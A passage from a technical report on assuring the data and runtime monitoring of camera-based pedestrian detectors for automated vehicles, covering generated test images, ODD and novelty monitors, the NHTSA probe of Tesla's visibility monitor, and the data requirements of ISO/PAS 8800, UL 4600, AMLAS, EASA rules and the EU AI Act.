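The main argument against learned generators is that they can inherit gaps in their training data. If the recorder saved only scenes in which an older detector fired, as in the earlier thought experiment, the training data contains hardly any pedestrians whom that detector would miss. When prompted for a person in dark clothes behind a van, the generator may therefore produce one who is easy to see. The new detector finds this person, and the test appears to cover the condition even though it used too easy an example. A conventional simulator can omit the same hard-to-see people, but its developers can look up the rule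 that places and dresses pedestrians, whereas a learned generator has no such rule to inspect.

Generated images may also fail to match their labels. Hagn describes networks that added a Mercedes star to synthetic street scenes while making them look like Cityscapes, because the recording car's bonnet ornament appears in the real images. One of Rosenzweig and colleagues' images contains a smudge that is almost the shape of a stop sign. If a detector reports a stop sign there, the test counts a false alarm, although the detector may have responded sensibly to the image. Cheng and colleagues asked the image generator DALL-E 3 to recreate KITTI scenes from descriptions but could not control the number and position of the cars. They had to label the images by hand, which removed one of the main advantages of synthetic data, and could compare only overall miss rates for nearby objects.

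World models make matched comparisons even harder. Testers could give a world model the first second of a real drive and let it generate the rest, but a pedestrian who crossed the road in reality might stay on the pavement in the generated version. Testers could then compare only miss rates over many drives. Safaei and colleagues list world models among methods that can improve realism and the range of conditions, but point out that neither improvement shows that a perception model relies on the same evidence as it does with real data.

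The National Academies report suggests using generative models as a source of training data, where their mistakes do less harm. If a detector learns something false from generated images, a test on real images can reveal it. If the test images are themselves generated, a failure is still worth investigating, because engineers can restage the scene on a test track. A low miss rate on generated test images is much weaker evidence. To test how far a generator can be trusted beyond its training data, developers could train it without a condition they have recorded, such as snow, and then use it to generate snowy scenes. Comparing the detector's misses on those scenes with its misses on the real snow recordings would show how well the generator reproduces a condition of that kind when it is missing from the training data.

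## Unforeseen and changing conditions after deployment

Developers can hold out images of a condition such as snow from a training set to test how a detector handles it, but only if they already know about the condition. Once the cars are in use, they also encounter conditions that nobody listed, and streets, cameras and software keep changing. No test before deployment can establish how a detector will perform under these conditions, so part of the safety argument depends on monitoring the system in operation and learning from what it encounters.

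### Novelty inside the ODD

The National Academies use the term "open world" for an environment in which a system will encounter novel objects even while it stays within its stated domain. Streets are open worlds. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes. That dataset has no class for dogs, so the network cannot classify the dog correctly. A different problem is a known class that looks unfamiliar, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter clothes. The network could still detect them, but if it fails to, a backup camera won't help.

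In Finding 3-3, the National Academies conclude that safety-critical systems in open worlds need an "outer loop", in which the system detects novelties and its developers identify them, collect data on them and retrain the system. If a self-driving car encounters a new type of vehicle, for example, the developers need data for both training and verification, and may have to change how the car plans its path around that vehicle.

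The loop starts with a novelty detector, which compares the network's internal representation of an object with those of known objects. Like feature-based coverage measures, it can miss differences between objects, because networks learn only the features their training task requires. If no lorry in the training images carried a load that stuck out behind it, the network may represent a lorry with three metres of protruding pipe exactly like any other lorry, and the detector will then raise no alarm.

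Engineers can test a novelty detector by holding out some unusual road users, such as horse-drawn carriages and people on stilts. If it flags nine of ten held-out kinds, it will flag about 90% of future kinds, provided the ten are typical of them. But the ten are probably easier to detect than average, because somebody had already thought of them. More generally, according to Finding 3-7, the validity of these components depends on the training data varying in every important way that novel and out-of-domain inputs will, and nobody can check this before deployment. Engineers can use Good-Turing estimation to estimate how often cars will meet a new kind of road user, but not whether the novelty detector will flag it.

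A detector that recognizes when a car has left the ODD is easier to test, because engineers can collect examples just beyond each stated limit, such as rain of 3 mm/h or a street without lamps. They still have to assume that these examples represent the ways cars will leave the ODD. Using separate teams for training and test data also helps.

### Changes after the test

A detector can also get worse without meeting anything new. The terms of the earlier formula for the data-generation process show where a change can enter and what an operator can watch:

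| Change | Term affected | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A new region, a wetter winter, new types of vehicle | Scenes, p(z) | Shares of driving by region, hour and weather; rate of novelty alarms |
| A software update that lengthens exposures | Camera state, p(s \| z) | Exposure time at a given light level |
| A scratched lens or a new image-processing step | Image, p(x \| z, s) | Sharpness and contrast at the same light level and exposure |
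| New rules for annotators | Label, p(y \| x, z) | Differences when annotators relabel an old sample |

Reweighting the existing test results is enough if only the mix of tested conditions has changed, but a change in the camera or the image requires a new test. For a change in image processing, engineers could run old raw recordings through the new software and compare the detector's misses with the old and new versions. Few engineers will have kept such recordings, but keeping a small, varied sample would be practical.

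### From a hazard to a list of measurements

The table covers general changes. To decide which conditions a particular system has to measure, designers can work backwards from its hazards. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a car that parks itself:

1. Start with a hazard, here that the object detector fails to detect a pedestrian.
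2. Trace its causes in a fault tree until each branch ends in conditions the car can measure.
3. Give each condition a unit and limits. They measure fog by visibility in metres and light in lux.
4. Convert the tree into a Bayesian network. Experts supply the first probabilities, and data can refine them later. Further nodes represent the completeness of the training data and the model's own uncertainty.
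5. While the car drives, enter the current readings and compute how far the detector can be trusted.

For the pedestrian detector, such a tree would lead from a missed person to motion blur and then to exposure time, which is in the camera log. Another branch would lead to failed street lamps. A map shows where the lamps are but not whether they work, so the designer would have to add a light sensor.

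Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built only a proof of concept and have not yet measured the method's detection rate. They also used a decision tree to refine the limits from simulated drives, and two of its published rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h in light rain, with the same lighting and visibility, one rule places the car outside the ODD and the other places it inside. A person therefore has to check learned limits before a monitor enforces them.

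### Checking stated conditions

The simplest monitor compares a sensor reading with a limit, such as 2.5 mm/h of rain. It makes mistakes when the reading is wrong, and it misses any danger the ODD does not cover. Many conditions, such as worn lane markings, have no dedicated sensor, so the car needs a second perception model to recognise them, and that model also makes errors.

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can recognise operating conditions without special training. The test set had ten images for each of 232 conditions, from road markings to hail. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised the right condition in 73% of images, and GPT-4o did so in 72%. The prompt mattered more than the choice between these two models. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 40% when the prompt contained a single list of all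 the conditions. Reaching 72% took five separate prompts per image, with about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions in total.

Each of these images had only one label, so the researchers could not count false alarms. On a second dataset with simpler categories, 18% of GPT-4o's reports and 29% of Gemini's were wrong. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* concludes that the models are not reliable enough to be a car's only check, but could help to audit routes in advance. Both models have since been superseded, so the figures are a poor guide to current models' abilities. But the test was easier than driving, because the images mostly showed daylight and depicted each condition clearly.

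A monitor can also learn which conditions lead to misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* sorted images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, and learned for each group whether a standard detector tends to miss objects. The groups are "fuzzy", meaning that an image can partly belong to one. The resulting rules are readable. One links misses to dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and engineers can copy it into the ODD as an exclusion.

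As a run-time monitor, the fuzzy rules did badly. The table shows results for dangerous misses, meaning those in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead, as shares of all test images:

| Monitor | Dangerous misses flagged | Dangerous misses not flagged | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |

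According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than the alternatives, but here it flagged none of the dangerous misses. The paper's explanation is that the ODD had already excluded the worst conditions, leaving little to gain. Yet the neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, though it also raised a needless alarm on three out of four images. Only about a dozen images contained a dangerous miss, so the comparison is rough. The fuzzy rules are more useful for writing an ODD than for monitoring a moving car.

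### Detecting unusual inputs

A second type of monitor computes features from each image, measures how far they lie from those of the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Because it needs no list of conditions, it can react to things nobody listed, such as a mattress on the road.

However, how unusual an input is does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs rather than unusual images. For example, SMIRK's filter rejected the construction worker in about 8% of the close-range images and the other two test figures in only about 0.35%, though all three were new to it. Rejecting the construction worker counts as some success at detecting unusual people, but the filter's rejections caused misses.

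The opposite error occurs when the detector is wrong about an image that looks ordinary. A monitor based on distance from the training data misses these errors, however sensitive it is to strange images.

### Estimating the model's own uncertainty

A third approach estimates how uncertain the model is. Engineers can train several networks on the same task and compare their outputs. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian, and give 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.5, and the disagreement suggests that more training data would help. If all five give 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. Monte Carlo dropout, which Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use, imitates this with one network by repeating the calculation, each time switching off randomly chosen parts.

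A car can respond to uncertainty without knowing its cause. Besides slowing down, it can turn up its headlights or leave a lot of room around an unknown object that might move, as the National Academies suggest.

A monitor typically fails when the networks are confident but wrong. If all five networks assign a probability of 0.02 to the presence of a person in dark clothes who is really there, they agree, and the monitor raises no alarm. Object detectors also usually attach a confidence score only to the boxes they draw. In the KITTI recheck, the two detectors drew no box for 44% and 21% of pedestrians, respectively, so a monitor would have had no score for those pedestrians.

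Confidence scores can also lose their calibration, because it holds for an assumed distribution of inputs. When the cars move to a new region, predictions scored 0.9 may no longer be correct 90% of the time. Some methods update the calibration during operation, but they need a way to find out which predictions were correct.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a sensitive monitor raises mostly false alarms if departures from the ODD are rare. Suppose a monitor checks every ten seconds whether the car has left its ODD. It catches 95% of departures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, or about 278 hours of driving, the car is outside its ODD 100 times. (All numbers are invented.)

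The monitor catches 95 of the 100 departures. It also raises 999 false alarms, 1% of the remaining 99,900 checks. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct. In general, if b is the share of checks at which the car is outside its ODD, s the share of departures caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(departure | alarm) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it then catches fewer departures:

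| Setting | Departures caught | Departures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Strict | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

The sensitive setting gives a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A supervising driver would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and a driverless car that stopped for each one would be a hazard in dense traffic. The strict setting reduces this to one false alarm in almost three hours but misses six times as many departures. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove many false alarms if they were independent, but low sun can cause one after another. It would also delay the response by another ten seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres.

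The share of the monitor's alarms that are correct depends on where the car drives. If a fleet moves to a foggy coast where 10% of checks fall outside the operational design domain, 91% of the sensitive monitor's alarms are correct, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Choosing the threshold therefore requires an estimate of how often cars will be outside that domain, which is part of the operational distribution.

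### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a monitor of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. The monitor, called the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

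NHTSA opened the first stage of the investigation in October 2024, covering four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also examining six more incidents. Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. NHTSA has not established that the 3.2 million vehicles are defective.

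In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025, the company stated that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA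 asks Tesla whether this and other public statements match what the system can do.

In the letter, NHTSA also requests much of the evidence discussed in this section. For two versions of the monitor, it asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, the counts of correct and false alarms, and the thresholds. It asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and whether changes meant to reduce needless braking led to more missed detections. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

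These are requests for information, and the agency does not attribute the crashes to gaps in the training data in any of its documents. The count of nine crashes alone is also not enough to calculate the monitor's miss rate, which depends on how often cars with FSD engaged entered poor visibility and how often the monitor warned in time. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

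Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site, described it as under way.

### Returning field data to the dataset

A large fleet encounters many rare events, but its developers can learn from one only if something causes the car to record it and someone then recognises what it shows. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post arguing that the company's cars cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". That mileage does not by itself give developers data on every rare event.

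Using a run-time monitor to choose which scenes to save creates a new selection bias. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians in a month and the detector misses 1,000 of them, or 1%. The monitor flags 3,000 pedestrians, including 600 of those missed, and the cars send back only the flagged scenes. The returned data has a miss rate of 20% and omits the other 400 missed pedestrians.

The developers then retrain the detector on these scenes. In the next month, it misses only 60 of the 3,000 flagged pedestrians, but it still misses the 400 that the monitor fails to flag. The miss rate in the returned data has fallen from 20% to 2%, while the true rate has fallen only from 1% to 0.46%. Further rounds would keep improving the detector on pedestrians the monitor flags without reducing the other 400 misses.

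As with the earlier detector-triggered recordings, the remedy is to save a random sample as well. If the cars in the first month had also kept one encounter in 100 regardless of the monitor, annotators would have found about four missed pedestrians whom the monitor had not flagged. Each represents about 100 unflagged misses, so the estimated total is 600 + 4 × 100 = 1,000 misses. With only four such cases, the true total could be between about 700 and 1,600, but annotators could not have discovered the unflagged misses from the flagged scenes alone.

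The same sample can reveal gradual change. It contains 1,000 pedestrians a month, and a detector with a 1% miss rate misses about ten of them. If the operator investigates whenever the monthly number of misses reaches 18, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 70 months. If worn lenses double the miss rate, the operator has about a 70% chance of noticing within a month. Annotators have to label these scenes from scratch, as in any check of the reference labels.

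Training on a newly discovered kind of object improves the detector, but the object is then no longer novel and cannot help to test the novelty detector. Developers can use such objects for both purposes by training second copies of the two models without them and using those copies only for tests. The cars on the road then benefit from the new data at once, and the test copies show whether this type of novelty detector would have noticed the objects without having been trained on them.

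## What safety standards and regulators require

Seven documents are the most relevant to how developers of perception models must handle data. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 mainly concern road vehicles. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 and the draft standard ED-324 concern aviation. The AMLAS method and Article 10 of the EU's AI Act apply across sectors. None of the published documents sets a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of test images. In December 2026, none of the seven legally bound the maker of a pedestrian detector for cars.

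### ISO 21448 and failures without a fault

The older car safety standard ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. A pedestrian detector can miss someone even when every part works as designed, for example because low sun dazzles the camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards.

Its central term is the triggering condition, a condition in a scenario that sets off a chain of events ending in hazardous behaviour. Low sun on a wet road is one if the detector then loses a pedestrian and the car fails to brake. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

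| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses a dry street at noon | Low sun on a wet road, after tests have shown the effect |
| Unknown | A carnival costume nobody thought of, which the detector handles well | A man in work clothes, before SMIRK's final test |

Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its ODD. They can only collect evidence that few unknown ones remain, for instance by driving on public roads. They choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of hazardous events, and derive a validation target from it, such as a number of hours to drive. The standard prescribes neither number. If a developer accepts one hazardous event in 100,000 hours, the 3/n rule gives a target of about 300,000 hours without a hazardous event.

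A fleet that drives only during office hours could reach a target for total driving time, so developers need to know how the fleet accumulated its hours before they can interpret them. But ISO 21448 addresses this question through scenarios and covers datasets in much less detail.

### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is devoted to data. The document applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary standard that ISO must convert into a full one or withdraw within six years.

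Clause 11 describes a life cycle for datasets. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, explain its stages and apply them to driving data at the chip maker Qualcomm. For the pedestrian detector, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Find out how flaws in the data could cause harm | The recorder saves only scenes in which an older detector fired |
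| Requirements | Derive them from the ODD, the safety requirements and the analysis | The data must include people whom the older detector missed |
| Design | Choose sources, extra information to log, and splits | Save one scene every ten minutes and log what triggered each recording |
| Implementation | Collect, generate and label the data | Annotators label the scenes without seeing the detector's output |
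| Verification | Check the dataset against its requirements | Count the randomly saved scenes for each condition |
| Validation | Check that the dataset suits its purpose | Compare miss rates on the dataset with those in a road trial |
| Maintenance | Update the data when conditions change | Add a new type of scooter |

Engineers carry out safety analysis alongside requirements, design and implementation, so a flaw they discover during labelling can lead to a new requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend combining fault trees, HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, and system-theoretic process analysis. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take a single step, such as drawing bounding boxes, and work out how it could fail and what would follow. They use system-theoretic process analysis to find hazards that arise from interactions between steps. For example, it could reveal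 that a fleet's detector, retrained only on scenes flagged by a monitor, keeps missing the same people even though every step works as intended.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties that a dataset should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Some of these can't be judged from the files alone. Independence, for example, means that no information leaks between datasets through their sources or methods of collection, so a tester has to know which images came from the same drive or street.

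ISO has listed the document as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. The same listing shows two preliminary projects to revise it, 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned. The December 2024 edition remains current.

### Qualcomm's example requirements

Abbaspour and colleagues give three requirements to show how developers can turn these properties into checks. The numbers are their own, not ISO's:

- The real-world test set contains at least 2,200 frames.
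- The training and validation sets for a segmentation network contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated.
- Annotated pedestrians are at most 70% hidden.

A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails the second check, which is useful because it reveals that 1,500 images never went through labelling. Under the third check, a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes, but one who is 70.1% hidden fails. A recorded figure of 70.0% also fails if the annotator miscalculated it.

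All three checks are easy to automate, but none concerns where the images came from, so 10,000 annotated images of one street would pass. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the example contains no calculation. A rough calculation is possible for the test set. If the 2,200 frames are independent, each shows one pedestrian, and the detector misses none, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 in 730. If the frames come from drives of 300 frames each, with a correlation of 0.1 between frames in the same drive, they are equivalent to only about 71 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 1 in 24.

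The limit on occlusion could make the evidence worse. It excludes people who are more than 70% hidden, so the measured miss rate doesn't cover cases such as a child just starting to step out from behind a van. The requirement also doesn't demand any difficult cases, so a dataset of fully visible people would pass.

Abbaspour and colleagues also assess nine datasets, simulators and studies against the nine properties. None explicitly addresses representativeness. KITTI gets the top rating for correctness, although relabelling has since revealed hundreds of pedestrians without a bounding box. The ratings record which properties a work addresses, but a safety case needs evidence of whether the data have them.

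### UL 4600 and its independent assessor

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must present a safety case, which an independent assessor checks. The standard contains long lists of topics and known pitfalls, called prompts, that the safety case must address or justify omitting. For machine learning, the prompts include whether the training and test data are adequate.

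A company therefore can't ignore where its data came from, but it can choose how to argue that the data are good enough. Whether that argument succeeds depends heavily on the assessor. An assessor who knows how recorders select scenes will ask how many scenes were skipped, while another may accept the total mileage.

UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, which are measured values with limits, to check whether claims in the safety case still hold. An indicator can monitor the operational distribution directly. Suppose the developers assume in the safety case that 5% of pedestrians appear in the rain, and set a limit of 8%. If the fleet's logs show 9% in a wet autumn, the developers have to re-examine the argument even if no crash has occurred.

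### The data argument in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, from defining the scope of the safety case to deploying the model. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template of claims and evidence that developers fill in for their own system. Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build SMIRK's safety case.

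The third stage concerns data. Its top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient, and two further claims support it:

1. The requirements on the data are good enough to make a safe model possible. The evidence is a report that justifies them.
2. The data meet these requirements. This splits into one claim each for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, with validation results as evidence.

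Developers also keep a data generation log, which records how they collected, preprocessed and augmented the data, why they chose these methods, and what problems they encountered. In the argument pattern, the log provides context for the second claim, while the validation results are the evidence.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stage with a detector for stop signs and other British road signs:

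| Property | Meaning | Example requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the system and its surroundings | Only signs found on UK roads; images like those from the car's camera | German images, with irrelevant signs removed; a different camera with the same resolution |
| Completeness | The data include every feature that could affect the model, for all classes | Every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Synthetic images added because heavy rain was too rare |
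| Accuracy | Collection, preprocessing and labelling vary only within set limits | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained annotators and random checks |
| Balance | There are enough samples of each class | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class; surplus speed signs dropped |

Some of these answers are weak. Removing the foreign signs still leaves thousands of pictures with signs on the wrong side of the road for Britain, because Germans drive on the right and most of their signs stand there, while British signs stand mainly on the left. Two cameras with the same resolution can still differ in exposure time and noise removal. A reviewer who knew how the images were produced would probably reject both answers, but one who checked only that every box in the argument pattern was filled in would accept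 them.

The completeness requirement is hard to meet. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible, but if all were possible, one image of each combination for a hundred kinds of sign would come to 172,800 images. The example doesn't include this total or the number of combinations that appear in the data.

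AMLAS calls for final test data that the development team has not used. These data need not be balanced or complete, and should contain a disproportionate number of realistic cases that are likely to be difficult for the model. Developers then have to reweight the results to estimate the miss rate in use.

### EASA's proposal for aviation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published draft rules for comment as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wants to apply it first in the areas of aviation that the Act names, and later in others.

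In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says its framework expects applicants to control how they collect, select and label data, as well as the data's quality and representativeness. This is because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets, and discuss data sources before any detailed route to approval. This comes close to treating analysis of the data's origin as a precondition.

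Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the more detailed objectives in EASA's earlier guidance. Applicants must define quality requirements for their data, check the data against them, and be able to trace each version of a model back to the raw recordings. They must also quantify a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. The usual mathematical bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the development data, so even a precise bound derived from lit streets does not cover unlit ones.

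According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the consultation closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year for a second proposal, which is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. That proposal was also still outstanding in September. EASA's list of the rules it would affect includes those for aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic.

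Until the new rules arrive, regulators can address individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the existing rules did not foresee. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* justifies one on the grounds that the current certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

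### ED-324 and the American objection

Aviation authorities usually leave technical detail to industry standards. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft's section on data management covers quality criteria, collection methods, preparation, and the division of data into training, validation and test sets.

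Its first edition will apply only to less critical functions. Aviation assigns assurance levels according to the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) down to E (none). The working group could agree on guidance for levels C and D, but not for A and B. EASA will not at first accept machine learning at levels A and B either. A perception model whose failure could by itself bring down an aircraft therefore cannot be approved under this standard, regardless of its data.

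The draft is late. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists another meeting for 7 December. A companion report with use cases is delayed further. Jahn (2025) planned it for the second quarter of 2026 in slides for the working group, but EUROCAE now lists it for 30 June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more fundamental concern, that the standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of each model, including expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. It also wants them to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

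The FAA has agreed on how one applicant, Collins Aerospace, can show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The company had to provide test results and describe its datasets, how it collected and curated them, and the conditions for which it designed the network. The FAA made no allowance for the network being only a small part of a larger system. The network processes no images and pilots can ignore its advice, so the case is weak evidence of what the agency would accept for a camera-based system that detects runways.

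### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 is the only one of the seven documents that is already law. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training, validation and test data, and it covers the data-generation process more explicitly than most technical standards. Providers must deal with:

- how they collected the data and where the data came from
- how they annotated, cleaned and updated them
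- what they assume the data measure and represent
- which biases could harm people's health and safety
- which gaps remain and how to close them

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. There is no numerical definition of "sufficiently". The data must reflect the place and setting of use to the extent the purpose requires. A provider who trained a system in Arizona and sells it in Norway would therefore have to consider whether the data account for snow.

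The article does not yet apply to any high-risk system, because the EU postponed the relevant part of the Act just before it was due to start. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products listed in section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

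Cars and aircraft are in section B of the same annex, and Article 10 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the Act amends each sector's laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing new technical rules. Article 108 does this for aviation, which is why EASA drafted NPA 2025-07. Articles 107 and 109 do it for motor vehicles.

The same detector can fall under different rules depending on where someone installs it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as transport, as high-risk. If a city used a pedestrian detector to keep traffic lights red while someone was still crossing, Article 10 would probably apply from December 2027. The article would not apply directly, even after that date, if a manufacturer built the detector into a car's emergency brake.

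Standards bodies are writing more detailed specifications for the products that Article 10 will cover. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* describes a new one, IEC PAS 63621:2026, that covers data from planning and acquisition to decommissioning. The specification's data criteria include accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and are similar to those in ISO/PAS 8800.

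### Seven documents compared

| Document | What it requires about the data's origin | Evidence | Numerical limit | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Mainly indirect, through the search for triggering conditions | Analysis, simulation, road tests | Set by the developer | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety analysis of the dataset, traceability, independence | Assurance argument, checks on the dataset | Set by the developer | No |
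| UL 4600 | An argument that the data are adequate | Safety case, independent assessment, field indicators | Set by the developer | No |
| AMLAS | A log of collection, preprocessing and augmentation | Completed argument pattern, validation results | Set by the developer | No |
| NPA 2025-07 | Controls on collection, selection, labelling and representativeness | Evidence in proportion to the risk | None for coverage or representativeness | No, but special conditions can bind single projects |
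| ED-324 (draft) | Methods of collection, preparation and splitting | Records of the development process | None published | No |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Collection, origin, preparation, assumptions and gaps | Technical documentation | None | Law, but not yet applicable; never directly for cars and aircraft |

A standard with a "no" in the last column can still matter. A car manufacturer can require a camera supplier to follow ISO/PAS 8800 by contract, and a regulator can name ED-324 as an accepted way to meet its rules.

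### Could a dataset of unknown origin pass?

One way to tell whether a document makes the analysis a real precondition is to consider a developer who buys 100,000 labelled street images and knows nothing about how they were produced.

A developer that cannot document how its data was recorded and labelled would lack the data generation log that AMLAS calls for, so it could not support its claim that the data is relevant. It also could not state the origin of the data, as Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires. Under ISO/PAS 8800, it could not show traceability or independence, and it would have no recording or labelling process to examine in its safety analysis. Nor could it answer EASA's questions about how the data was selected and labelled.

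The result is less certain under the other standards. A developer could meet much of ISO 21448 through scenario analysis and road tests of the whole car, with little reference to the purchased images. Under UL 4600, the result would depend on the assessor, and under ED-324 it will depend on the final text.

The standards and regulations require a description of the data's origin, but the reviewer decides whether it has to be good enough to support the measured miss rate. If a dataset's seller supplied one page saying the data was "recorded in several European cities in varied weather, labelled by trained staff", that would formally satisfy most of these documents. It would still omit the rule for what the recorder saved, the deleted files and the streets the cars never took. The reviewer sees this description as one item in a large file, alongside hazard analyses, architecture documents and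 test logs.

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 put data requirements before data collection, so developers should consider how to select data before they record any. Both allow teams to revise earlier stages. This is sensible, but a team can misuse it by writing the requirements to fit a dataset it already owns.

### Paperwork without thresholds

Critics of this approach argue that a company can produce every required document and still have a dangerous detector. SMIRK's safety case is complete, yet the system met its limit on misses only because the limit applied to the average over all human figures, not to the construction worker alone. An argument for the approach is that outsiders could discover the problem only because Borg and colleagues had published the counts.

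Companies can also come to treat documentation as the goal rather than as evidence that their data are suitable. For example, intacs' *DM SPICE EU Acts* (2026) matches the AI Act's duties on data quality, provenance and representativeness with the items of a model for assessing how companies manage data. Such an assessment can establish that a company has a procedure for checking representativeness, but not that its night images were taken on streets representative of where the system will be used.

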